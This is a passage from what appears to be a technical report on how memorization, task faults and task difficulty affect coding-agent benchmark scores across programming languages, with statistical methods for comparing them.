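To check the tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue left open. In 26, they checked for behavior that the issue didn't describe, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults. The tests for one pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. A SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the developers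 fixed all three in one pull request.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. Even if the other 362 tasks are sound, 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and an agent that solved everything else would score 83.6%. To score higher, it would have to guess what the tests require or recall the real fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. If memory explains all 31, it added about 6 points to the model's score.

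OpenAI also looked for recall directly in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For every task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the gold patch and the tests, and up to 15 turns to get one of these models to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5 could change its questions and even write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information came out, and a second one checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then read the strongest cases:

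- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a Django issue and produced the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of another Django task and reproduced the corrected pattern for valid usernames, with the right line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for an Astropy task and quoted a comment from it word for word.

The Claude example is weaker than it looks. The fix deleted the lines that Claude quoted, so an agent would see them when it opened the unfixed file. Remembering them mostly helps the agent find the right place.

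OpenAI gives no contamination rate for any of the three models. Its method is good at showing that a model has seen a task, but a questioner that has the answer and 15 turns may draw out memorized details that the model would never produce in ordinary work. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

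A simpler test compares recall across projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a repository's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models could not see the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if the gold patch changed that file.

| Correct file named (%) | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
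|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 73 | 68 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69 | 71 | 65 |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 59 | 56 | 46 |
| Other popular Python repositories | 55 | 56 | 53 |
| C# repositories | 30 | 36 | 25 |

When the issue didn't mention a file path or an import statement, o3 still named the right file in 70% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47% of tasks from other popular Python repositories.

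Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized both the individual tasks and the general layout of the SWE-bench repositories. Their results support the first conclusion much better than the second. All ten models scored 14 to 22 points lower on newer issues from the same repositories than on SWE-bench Verified. But each model's scores on the newer issues and on other Python repositories were within 7 points of each other, and four models did better on the other repositories. Familiarity with a repository such as Django seems to help less than having seen the particular issue. The newer issues may also be harder. Some may predate a model's training cutoff, which would hide part of the effect.

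The C# result matters most for the language gap, though it comes from only 75 tasks. o3 scored 46 points lower in C# than on SWE-bench Verified and 25 points lower than on the other popular Python repositories, so more than half of the gap is not specific to SWE-bench. That part may exist because models were trained on less C# or because C# file paths are harder to guess.

Two further tests looked for copied text. Liang and colleagues removed the functions that needed fixing from a file and asked models to rewrite them. In SWE-bench Verified, 35% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's answers matched the developers' code, compared with 18% for newer issues from the same repositories. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 8% on SWE-bench Verified and 12% in C#, so matches can also come from standard phrasing. In the other test, models saw only the lines just before a fix, and Claude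 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the developers' patch exactly in 32% of tasks. Nobody ran that test on other repositories, so we don't know how often a model would guess a short change correctly.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the file test with two Claude models. They compared SWE-bench Verified with two dated batches of SWE-rebench tasks and with BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects. These are the results for Claude 3.5:

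| Issues with the right files named (%) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, September 2025 | BeetleBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files, from the issue alone | 65 | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| At least one file, from the issue alone | 73 | 35 | 34 | 43 |
| All files, with a list of the repository's files | 76 | 43 | 28 | 21 |
| At least one file, with the list | 84 | 87 | 74 | 69 |

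The striking result in the top row partly reflects the size of the fixes. Most gold patches in SWE-bench Verified change a single file, so naming all the files is often no harder than naming one. The second row is a fairer comparison and still shows an advantage of at least 30 points.

In the last row, the advantage over the January 2025 tasks disappears. A real agent can always list, search and read the files, so recalling a path may save it a few steps without changing whether it solves the task. The file test is good evidence that models have seen SWE-bench tasks, but it can't show how many points this adds to their scores.

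### Disguising a familiar repository

To measure the effect on scores, Chen, Yang and colleagues ran agents on SWE-bench Verified tasks whose code no longer looked familiar (*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, 2026). A translation program between the agent and the repository changed the project's own names throughout, so Django's `QuerySet` might appear as `LedgerSuite`. The program restored the original names in the agent's commands before running them. The team also reworded the issues, reordered functions and rewrote code near the bug. They ran the tests on the altered code to confirm that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken.

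Scores fell for every model. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. Memorization seems to depend more on names in the code than on the wording of the issue.

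New names could also make the code harder to understand for an agent that had never seen it. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 tasks (17.27%) each time, with and without the disguise. This is encouraging but not conclusive. On SWE-bench Verified the model lost about a quarter of its successes, which here would be only four or five tasks, and a loss that small could easily be offset by chance.

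The disguise also takes away ordinary familiarity with a project, and relying on that familiarity isn't cheating. A developer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if every name changed. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but produced the same patch. So the 6 to 11 points that the first three models lost probably overstate how much they gained from remembering particular fixes. The experiment covered only Python, so we don't know whether disguising a well-known Rust or Java project would have the same effect.

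### Removing tasks that the model may have seen

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) is the only study that has applied the same contamination filter to full agent runs in Python and another language and published the results for each. It removes a task if the model shows signs of having trained on the repository and the fix was still in the repository at the model's training cutoff. To check for training on the repository, it asks the model to complete rare words from the project's code. On three models with known training data, the method separated contaminated tasks from clean ones well, and it wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the clean tasks.

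Wu and colleagues applied it to published runs on SWE-bench Verified and on the 128 Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it removed 69% of the Python tasks and 55% of the Java tasks, so contamination is a problem in Java too.

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Python (%) | Java (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 63.2 | 23.4 | 39.8 |
| Remaining tasks | 53.9 | 19.0 | 34.9 |
| Remaining tasks, with the original mix of difficulty | 56.8 | 19.5 | 37.3 |

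The last row adjusts for difficulty because the filter also changed the mix of tasks. Fixes that take an engineer over an hour made up 9% of the Python tasks before filtering and 14% afterward, so part of the drop comes from harder tasks rather than memorization. Restoring each difficulty level to its original weight leaves the gap only 2.5 points smaller than it was initially.

Six models have results in both Python and Java. Their gaps shrink by 4 to 11 points without the adjustment for difficulty and by 0 to 8 points with it. These figures are rough because only 58 to 71 Java tasks remain for each model and the best Python and Java runs may have used different scaffolds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the standard error of the remaining gap is about 6.5 points.

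The filter also misses some contamination. Most of the tasks it keeps are old, and developers have since rewritten or removed the fixed code. A model could still have read the original fix in an older copy of the project or in the discussion around it. If the filter misses more of these cases in Python than in Java, the estimate would be too low.

Memorization seems to affect scores less in newer models. After filtering, the best GPT-4 result on SWE-bench Verified fell by 42.5% of its original value, while the best result from a 2025 Doubao model fell by 5.2%. Yet in tests by Liang and colleagues, exact copying rose from 12% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for Claude 4 Opus. Both trends can hold if newer models remember more but can also solve more of the tasks without remembering them.

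### Evidence against a large effect

Anthropic used a different filter for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a Claude model compared each submitted patch with the original fix and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. Identical code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not. If a task was flagged for any model, Anthropic removed it from the scores of all models.

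The public notes *Claude Mythos Preview* list unfiltered scores of 93.9% for Mythos Preview and 80.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and 87.3% and 77.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. At a filtering threshold that removed 8–15% of the tasks, Mythos Preview's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points, and it stayed clearly ahead at every other threshold. Scale Labs notes that Anthropic later screened SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual in a similar way for Opus 4.7 and excluded flagged tasks from the headline scores.

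This is good evidence that the newer model is better, but weak evidence about the language gap, because both models could have the same advantage in Python. The filter also detects memorization only if it shows in the patch. A model that has memorized which file to change or what to call a function, but writes the rest itself, would pass. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) makes the more general objection that tests of finished text don't show how the model produced it. It also cites a manual review of SWE-bench in which 32.67% of successful patches had their solution in the issue or its comments, so a patch can match the original fix even if the model never saw that fix in training.

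Anthropic's score is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed about 50 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI called faulty, even if it solved every other task. The engineers who audited the tasks may have been too strict, or the model may be very good at guessing what developers would choose. The model may also remember those choices without copying whole patches, and Anthropic's filter would probably miss that.

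Another piece of evidence comes from Kabir, who broke down Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on SWE-bench Multilingual by year:

| Year of the task | Tasks | Resolved | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and earlier | 38 | 16 | 42.1 |
| 2022 | 54 | 24 | 44.4 |
| 2023 | 75 | 27 | 36.0 |
| 2024 | 117 | 54 | 46.2 |
| 2025 | 16 | 7 | 43.8 |

Prathifkumar and colleagues put the model's training cutoff at November 2024, so it should not have seen the 2025 fixes. It did about as well on those tasks as on older ones. But there are only 16 tasks from 2025, and with so few, a difference of up to about 25 points from the older tasks could be due to chance.

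Even a larger sample with the same result wouldn't show that the language gap is real. The table shows no effect of task age in languages other than Python, which is also what we would expect if models had memorized Python tasks and little else. Checking this requires the same breakdown for Python, but SWE-bench Verified can't provide it for current models because all its tasks are too old.

### Fresh tasks, copyleft code and private code

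The most direct remedy is to use tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. The SWE-rebench leaderboard adds new Python tasks in dated batches, so researchers can test each model only on tasks created after the model's release. The batches are small, and each becomes outdated as newer models train on later data. Scores on these batches are also not comparable with scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 46.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of those in the March 2026 batch, but the difference may be because the new tasks are harder.

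Measuring the false part of the gap takes old and new tasks in both languages. If *r* is the resolution rate in each group, the estimate is

$$(r_{\text{Py}}^{\text{old}} - r_{\text{Py}}^{\text{new}}) - (r_L^{\text{old}} - r_L^{\text{new}})$$

This works even if new tasks are harder, as long as the added difficulty lowers scores by about the same number of points in each language. But it needs many tasks. With rates near 50% and *n* tasks per group, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting a 10-point effect takes about 400 tasks in each of the four groups, and a 5-point effect takes about 1,600.

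SWE-bench Pro relies on licences and secrecy instead. Its public and held-out tasks come from copyleft projects, whose licences require anyone distributing modified versions to share the source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected model developers to avoid training on such code, but nothing physically stops them, and OpenAI found some signs of contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which repaired or retired 480 of the 731 public tasks, stops agents from looking up the fixes during a test. But according to the paper, the fixes are older than the models tested, so they could still have been in the training data.

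The benchmark's commercial set is better protected because its code was never public, but outsiders also can't check its tests. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published benchmarks or marking them with canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that let developers find the files and remove them from training data. These measures don't hide fixes that are already in public repositories.

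Memorization can now inflate scores on multilingual benchmarks from 2025, as it can on SWE-bench. SWE-bench Multilingual draws on projects such as Redis, Terraform, Laravel and three.js, which are as famous in their own languages as Django is in Python. Of its 300 tasks, 284 date from 2024 or earlier, so a model with a 2026 training cutoff could have read nearly every fix. As these tasks become better known, scores in other languages may rise and the gap with Python may shrink even if agents get no better at working in those languages.

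### How much of the gap memory could explain

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual than on the Python-only SWE-bench Verified. Removing tasks it may have seen lowers its Python score by about 9 points, or 6 after adjusting for difficulty. Even if memory gave it no help in the other languages, 11 to 14 points of the gap would remain, so memorization could explain up to about half of it. The share is probably smaller, because the model had likely seen some of the multilingual fixes too. Memorization explains perhaps 2 to 5 points of the 40-point gap to Java on Multi-SWE-bench.

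The SWE-PolyBench results also suggest that memorization isn't the only cause, since agents did better in Python even though the benchmark contains no SWE-bench repositories. For the newest models, the gap between Python and other languages is often only a few points, so memorization could account for all of it or even hide better performance in another language.

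## Separating the effect of language from the difficulty of tasks

Memorization explains at most about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 20-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The rest may have little to do with language either, because the two benchmarks use different projects and nobody tried to make their tasks equally hard.

To measure the effect of language alone, an agent would have to attempt the same tasks in the same projects, written in another language. If $r_L(T)$ is the agent's resolution rate on a set of tasks $T$ in language $L$, the gap between Python and Rust has two parts:

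$$r_{\text{Py}}(T_{\text{Py}}) - r_{\text{Rust}}(T_{\text{Rust}}) = \underbrace{r_{\text{Py}}(T_{\text{Py}}) - r_{\text{Rust}}(T_{\text{Py}})}_{\text{effect of language}} + \underbrace{r_{\text{Rust}}(T_{\text{Py}}) - r_{\text{Rust}}(T_{\text{Rust}})}_{\text{difference in tasks}}$$

The term $r_{\text{Rust}}(T_{\text{Py}})$ is the score on the Python tasks after their projects have been rewritten in Rust. The usual benchmarks don't measure it, so they give only the sum of the two parts.

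### How the tasks differ

Human annotators rated 77.1% of the tasks in the original Multi-SWE-bench medium or hard, compared with 61.2% in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose an agent resolves easy tasks 40 points more often than the others, whatever the language. The difference in the mix then accounts for

$$(0.771 - 0.612) \times 40 \approx 6 \text{ points}$$

of the gap. Even an agent that solved every easy task and nothing else would have a gap of only 16 points. MopenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30 points lower in Java than OpenHands did in Python, so this difference in mix is probably not the whole explanation. But the labels are coarse, different people assigned them in each benchmark, and "medium or hard" may include more of the very hard tasks in one language than in another.

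Other features of a task also predict whether an agent will succeed. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied attempts by one open model at 45,769 Python tasks. They described each task with 54 measurements of its gold patch, repository and issue text. Given one task that the agent solved and one that it didn't, a statistical model trained on these measurements picked out the solved one about 86% of the time. The most useful signs of difficulty were large repositories and fixes scattered over many places. Most of the tasks were artificial bugs from SWE-smith and the rest were real issues, so part of the statistical model's accuracy may come from telling these two kinds of task apart.

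Benchmarks differ greatly on both features. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) reports that 86% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified change a single file, while 30% of its own tasks, which are refactorings in seven languages, change more than ten. SWE-PolyBench's TypeScript repositories have several times as many files as its Python ones. Human reviewers removed vague issues from SWE-bench Verified, while other benchmarks relied more on models to do this.

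A single project can affect the gap between languages as much as any of these factors. *Kozuchi Agent* ran the same model and scaffold on two benchmarks and resolved 374 of 500 Python tasks (74.8%) in SWE-bench Verified but 41 of 128 Java tasks (32.0%) in Multi-SWE-bench. The agent solved none of the 38 Logstash tasks. Without them, its Java rate would be 45.6%, and the gap would shrink from 43 points to 29. The agent made a similar number of model calls per task in both languages, with a median of 529 in Java and 490 in Python. But in at least a quarter of the Java failures, the tests returned no results for the patched code, which never happened in Python. That looks more like a problem with builds or grading than with the agent's ability to write Java.

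### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Multilingual

Kabir's 2025 run is a good example because he published results for each repository as well as each language. He used SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a limit of $2.50 per task.

| Language | Resolved | Rate (%) | By repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 25 of 43 | 58.1 | nushell 5/5, bat 6/8, axum 4/7, tokio 5/9, ripgrep 1/2, coreutils 2/5, ruff 2/7 |
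| Java | 23 of 43 | 53.5 | RxJava 1/1, JavaParser 2/2, Druid 4/5, Gson 6/9, Lombok 7/17, Lucene 3/9 |
| PHP | 21 of 43 | 48.8 | Laravel 9/13, PhpSpreadsheet 5/10, PHP-CS-Fixer 5/10, Carbon 2/10 |
| Ruby | 19 of 44 | 43.2 | fastlane 5/7, Fluentd 6/12, fpm 1/2, Jekyll 2/5, RuboCop 5/16, Faker 0/2 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 15 of 43 | 34.9 | three.js 2/3, Vue 3/5, axios 3/6, Immutable 1/2, Preact 5/17, Docusaurus 1/5, Babel 0/5 |
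| Go | 13 of 42 | 31.0 | Terraform 3/5, Gin 3/8, Prometheus 3/8, Hugo 2/7, Caddy 2/14 |
| C and C++ | 12 of 42 | 28.6 | JSON for Modern C++ 1/1, Redis 5/12, fmt 3/11, Valkey 1/4, jq 2/9, MicroPython 0/5 |

The widest gap is between Rust and C/C++, at 29.6 points. If every task is independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.581 \times 0.419}{43} + \frac{0.286 \times 0.714}{42}} \approx 0.103$$

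and the 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 times that, or about 10 to 50 points.

But tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by a design effect. With *m* tasks per repository and a correlation ρ between the results of two tasks from the same repository, it is

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

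There are on average 6.1 Rust tasks and 7 C and C++ tasks per repository, so if ρ is 0.2, the variances grow by factors of 2.03 and 2.20, respectively. The interval then widens to about 0 to 59 points. If the calculation gives more weight to repositories with more tasks, as it should when the number of tasks varies, the interval becomes −2 to 61 points.

A correlation of 0.2 is probably too high for this benchmark. An analysis of variance on the table above, pooled over the seven groups, gives about 0.04, which would make the interval 7 to 52 points. The gap between nushell and ruff is large, but success rates on so few tasks vary a lot by chance. If every Rust task had the same 58% chance of success, the agent would solve two or fewer of ruff's seven tasks 12% of the time, and all five of nushell's 7% of the time.

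Clustering matters more when one repository supplies much of a benchmark. *Kozuchi Agent* reports an ordinary 95% interval of 70.8% to 78.4% for its Python score. It also reports an interval of 67.0% to 79.8% from a clustered bootstrap, which draws whole repositories at random, with replacement, and recomputes the score 10,000 times. The second interval is about as wide as an ordinary one from 180 independent tasks instead of 500. Django alone has 231 of the 500 tasks, so even a correlation between 0.01 and 0.02 among results from the same repository is enough to widen the interval this much. In Multi-SWE-bench, nearly all the Go tasks come from one program, so no formula can give a useful interval for Go projects in general.

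The gap between Rust and C/C++ is also the largest of the 21 pairwise gaps among the seven groups, and the largest gap tends to be partly due to chance. A standard correction for 21 comparisons widens even the unclustered interval to about −2 to 61 points.

The result doesn't depend on any single project. Leaving out one repository at a time puts Rust between 53% and 64%, and C and C++ between 23% and 32%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably do better on similar Rust tasks than on similar C and C++ tasks. But the gap may come from the projects rather than the languages. The Rust projects are mostly command-line tools and web or networking libraries, while the C projects include two database servers and an interpreter for microcontrollers. A database server might be harder to fix in any language.

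Kabir used patch size as a rough measure of difficulty and found that it didn't explain how the languages ranked. Rust fixes changed more lines on average, yet Rust had the highest rate. He suspected that both language and difficulty play a part, but his data can't separate them.

### Sixty tasks in each of five languages

SWE-rebench V2 (Badertdinov et al.) drew 60 tasks at random from its own dataset in each of five languages. Seven models attempted every task three times in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. This removes two of the usual problems, since the same pipeline produced all the tasks and the same scaffold ran them. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with 95% intervals in brackets. For Claude Opus 4.5, it also shows the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts.

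| Language | Opus 4.5 (%) | Opus 4.5, at least once in three (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Average of seven models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36.1 (24.0–48.3) | 36.7 | 20.6 (10.9–30.3) | 24.0 |
| JavaScript | 26.7 (16.0–37.3) | 31.7 | 24.4 (14.6–34.3) | 23.7 |
| Rust | 28.9 (18.4–39.4) | 38.3 | 21.7 (12.6–30.7) | 21.1 |
| Go | 15.0 (7.3–22.7) | 25.0 | 11.1 (4.8–17.5) | 13.2 |
| Scala | 19.4 (11.0–27.9) | 31.7 | 7.2 (2.3–12.2) | 8.8 |

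Opus 4.5 scored 21 points higher in Python than in Go (interval about 7 to 35). GPT-5.2 scored 4 points higher in JavaScript than in Python, but the interval runs from −10 to 18, so the order could easily reverse with other tasks. Only three of the seven models scored higher in Python than in JavaScript.

The intervals were only slightly narrower with three attempts per task than they would have been with one. In Python, Opus 4.5 solved 22 tasks at least once and succeeded in 65 of its 66 attempts at them, so the extra attempts mostly repeated the first result. In Al-Haque and Johnson's larger study, 82% of tasks had the same outcome in every attempt. A team with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more tasks rather than more attempts per task.

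Part of the gap between languages comes from how reliably the model solves tasks it is capable of solving. In Go, Opus 4.5 solved 15 tasks at least once, but only 27 of its 45 attempts at those tasks succeeded. If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the gap between Python and Go shrinks from 21 points to 12, and Rust moves slightly ahead of Python.

Averaging over seven models doesn't remove the effect of chance in which tasks were sampled. All seven attempted the same 60 Go tasks, so if those happened to be hard, every model's score fell. Using the same pipeline across languages also doesn't guarantee tasks of equal difficulty. The pipeline kept more Go tasks than Python tasks per thousand pull requests, and an issue that omits the name of a function used in the tests can stop a whole Go package's tests from compiling.

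Faulty tasks could explain a few points of the difference between the Go and Python scores. In a separate test of the dataset's quality labels, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 22% of attempts at clean tasks and 6% at confounded ones. If the share of confounded tasks were 30 percentage points higher in the Go sample than in the Python sample, that alone would lower the Go score by about 5 points. Publishing the labels for the 300 tasks with the results would show how much confounded tasks affected the difference.

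### What regression can and cannot identify

Researchers often try to adjust for difficulty with a regression. For agent *a* and task *i*, in language *L* and repository *R*, a typical model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ai}}{1-p_{ai}} = \alpha_a + \beta_L + \delta_{aL} + \gamma x_i + u_R$$

Here *p*<sub>ai</sub> is the agent's chance of success, and α<sub>a</sub> is its general ability. The term β<sub>L</sub> is the effect that a language has on all agents, while δ<sub>aL</sub> is one agent's strength or weakness in that language. Finally, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the set of measured features of the task, such as patch size, and *u*<sub>R</sub> is whatever else makes a repository easy or hard.

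Each repository in these benchmarks counts toward one language, so the data can't separate β<sub>L</sub> from *u*<sub>R</sub>. Raising β for Rust by 1 and lowering *u* by 1 for every Rust repository gives the same predictions. Software will still produce an estimate for Rust under the assumption that repository effects average zero within each language. But this amounts to assuming that the chosen Rust projects are no easier than the chosen C projects, which is in doubt.

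Controlling for more measurements helps only if they capture differences in task difficulty, and some also remove part of the language effect. If Go needs more lines than Python for the same fix, comparing only patches of equal length hides one way Go is harder. Controlling for other agents' results on the same tasks is even more misleading. *Kozuchi Agent* reports a regression on Python tasks in which patch size stopped mattering once the model included how often other agents succeeded. This control is reasonable within one language, but across languages it would hide any weakness in a particular language that all the agents share.

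The data can identify differences between agents. If two agents attempt the same tasks, the difficulty of those tasks affects both, so it cancels out when we subtract one agent's gap between Python and JavaScript from the other's. Opus 4.5 did 9.4 points better in Python than in JavaScript, and GPT-5.2 did 3.9 points worse, a difference of 13.3 points. Treating all four scores as independent gives an interval of −8 to 35. But the two models probably succeeded on many of the same tasks. If their results correlate at 0.7, the interval narrows to about 1 to 25. Finding the real correlation requires the result for each task, not just the totals. Even then, this is the second-largest difference among the 21 possible pairs of models, so part of it is probably luck.

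Such comparisons also depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or odds. The gap between Python and Go is 21 points for Opus 4.5, more than twice the 9.5 points for GPT-5.2. The contrast is milder in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which are 3.2 times as high in Python as in Go for Opus 4.5 and 2.1 times as high for GPT-5.2. The problem is worst when resolution rates are near zero. On *LoLBench*, the median agent resolved no tasks in six of the seven language groups, so for most agents its resolution rates are of very little use for measuring the effect of language.

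A model before and after training on Rust also counts as two agents. If both versions attempt the same Rust and Python tasks in the same scaffold, the change in each score doesn't depend on whether the Rust or Python tasks are harder, apart from this problem of scale. Cross-language transfer is therefore easier to measure than the language gap.

### Item response models

Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each agent. In the simplest version, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty *b*:

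$$p_{ai} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{aL}-b_i)}}$$

Giving each agent a separate ability in each language brings back the same ambiguity. Adding a constant *c* to every agent's Rust ability and to the difficulty of every Rust task changes no prediction, because

$$(\theta_{a,\text{Rust}}+c)-(b_i+c)=\theta_{a,\text{Rust}}-b_i$$

However many agents take the test, a weakness in Rust that they all share looks the same as a harder set of Rust tasks.

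The models still have other uses. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits each agent's ability into a language model part and a scaffold part, which could show whether a scaffold suits a language badly. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) estimates a new agent's full score from a small selection of tasks, using the recorded trajectories of earlier agents. Testing many agents in many languages would then require fewer task runs.

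However, some agents must have attempted both the Python tasks and the tasks in other languages. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* mirror, the original scaffolds apparently ran only on Python tasks and their multilingual adaptations only on the others. To put all the tasks on one scale, an analyst must assume that each adaptation is exactly as good as the original. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) notes that the developers of Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench treated these adaptations as engineering details instead of something to study. If adapting a scaffold made an agent worse, an item response model would attribute the drop to lower ability in the language or to harder tasks.

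### Matched and translated tasks

The ambiguity disappears if the same task exists in two languages. The duration bug in this report is a small example, since the Python and Go versions of the library can have the same fault, the same issue and equivalent tests. With *n* such pairs, let *s* be the number that the agent solves only in Python and *t* the number that it solves only in Go. The gap and its standard error are

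$$\frac{s-t}{n}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{s+t-\frac{(s-t)^2}{n}}$$

If 40 of 200 task pairs are solved only in Python and 20 only in Go, Python leads by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.8 points. With two unrelated sets of 200 tasks and success rates near 50%, the standard error would be 5 points, and the gap would still include any difference in difficulty between the sets.

No published repository-level study seems to have tested agents on the same issues in copies of a project translated into different programming languages, although matched problems exist for short standalone programs. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its agents receive a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 original programs are mostly in Rust, Go, C or C++. The tests check only the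 program's behavior, so agents can use any language.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues required models to write their solutions in a different language from the original code. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other models hardly changed. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of any particular language, because the models still chose among the remaining ones. The share of solutions in Python rose from 36% to 51%, so the GPT models may have improved by moving to a language that suited them. The Claude models may have done worse because they could rely less on memory of the original code, or because they were better at the languages they had to give up.

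Researchers could make this a proper test simply by assigning Python, Go or Rust at random for each attempt and keeping the program, tests and limits the same. This would measure how well agents write new programs, but finding a bug in someone else's Rust project takes different skills.

A study of bug fixing could copy the design used in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), where agents did the same tasks in a cleaner and a less clean version of each repository, graded by hidden tests. The new study would compare a Python version with a Rust version instead. However, the researchers in the 2026 paper chose the repositories, built both versions and wrote every task, so any bias in their choices affects the result.

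Translating a whole repository by hand would be slow, but agents can now do much of the work. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) translates real projects and checks the result by running tests, and supporting another language takes about 300 to 350 lines of code. Translated projects have problems of their own:

- The new code may read like Python written in Rust, and a model may find code that it wrote itself easier to repair.
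- Some bugs don't survive translation. A common Python crash comes from using a missing value as if it were present, and Rust's compiler rejects most code of that kind.
- A model that remembers the fix to the Python original may recognize the bug in the translation.

Translating projects in both directions would help with the problem of awkward translations. If agents do better in Python whether a project began in Python or in Rust, awkward translations can't be the main reason.

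### Snowflake's Java and C++ changes

The data company Snowflake published SnowPR in 2026, a benchmark of 65 pull requests from its own private code. Of these, 62 come from one huge repository, written mostly in Java and C++. Agents passed 80% of trials on changes to Java alone and 55% on changes that span Java and C++. Snowflake lists this result as an example of how features of its repository make tasks hard, and doesn't claim that agents are weak in C++.

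Having both languages in one repository removes some differences, such as the company, the build tool and the review process. Many others remain:

| Possible explanation | Relevant detail | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are weaker in C++ | Eight tasks are in the C++ execution engine | The pass rate on changes to C++ alone |
| Working across two languages is hard | Both sides of the interface must agree | Spanning changes against Java-only and C++-only changes of similar size |
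| The changes are larger or more scattered | The average fix has 262 lines in 4.0 files, and 34 tasks touch two or more modules | Java-only changes that touch as many modules |
| There are more ways to fail | Grading for 30 tasks runs through at least two build targets, and every test must pass | Java-only tasks with as many targets and tests |
| Builds are slow or run out of resources | A C++ task runs about 21,700 build actions before the agent starts and needs 32 GB of memory | How many failed trials ended in a build error or timeout |
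| The product area is difficult | The only area listed as spanning both languages is hybrid tables | Spanning changes in other areas |
| The repository's guidance for agents covers Java better | Agents can read instructions that Snowflake keeps in the code | The same tasks without the instructions |

Chance is also a strong candidate explanation. Snowflake lists only two tasks in the area that spans both languages, although changes filed under other areas may span them too. If there are only two, seven agents with three trials each made 42 attempts, and 55% is 23 successes. The agents could have passed one task all 21 times and the other only twice. We would learn little about other changes that span Java and C++ from hundreds more trials on the same two tasks.

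Task selection may have narrowed the gap. Snowflake's largest search covered the mostly Java part of the code, where a judge model picked out changes that needed deep reasoning. If the C++ tasks were not selected as strictly, the Java tasks are harder than typical Java changes, and the gap on ordinary work could be wider.

Matching tasks by predicted difficulty wouldn't separate the effect of language from that of difficulty here. In a later round, a judge model's predicted pass rates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the measured pass rates over 51 tasks. Prediction worked far better for Al-Haque and Johnson, perhaps because their tasks ranged from trivial to nearly impossible, while Snowflake had already removed most of the easy tasks.

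### How to report scores across languages

1. Name the benchmark and its version, the model, the scaffold, the limits and the number of attempts. Mention any change to the scaffold for a particular language.
2. Give the number of tasks solved and attempted for each language and each repository, as Kabir did.
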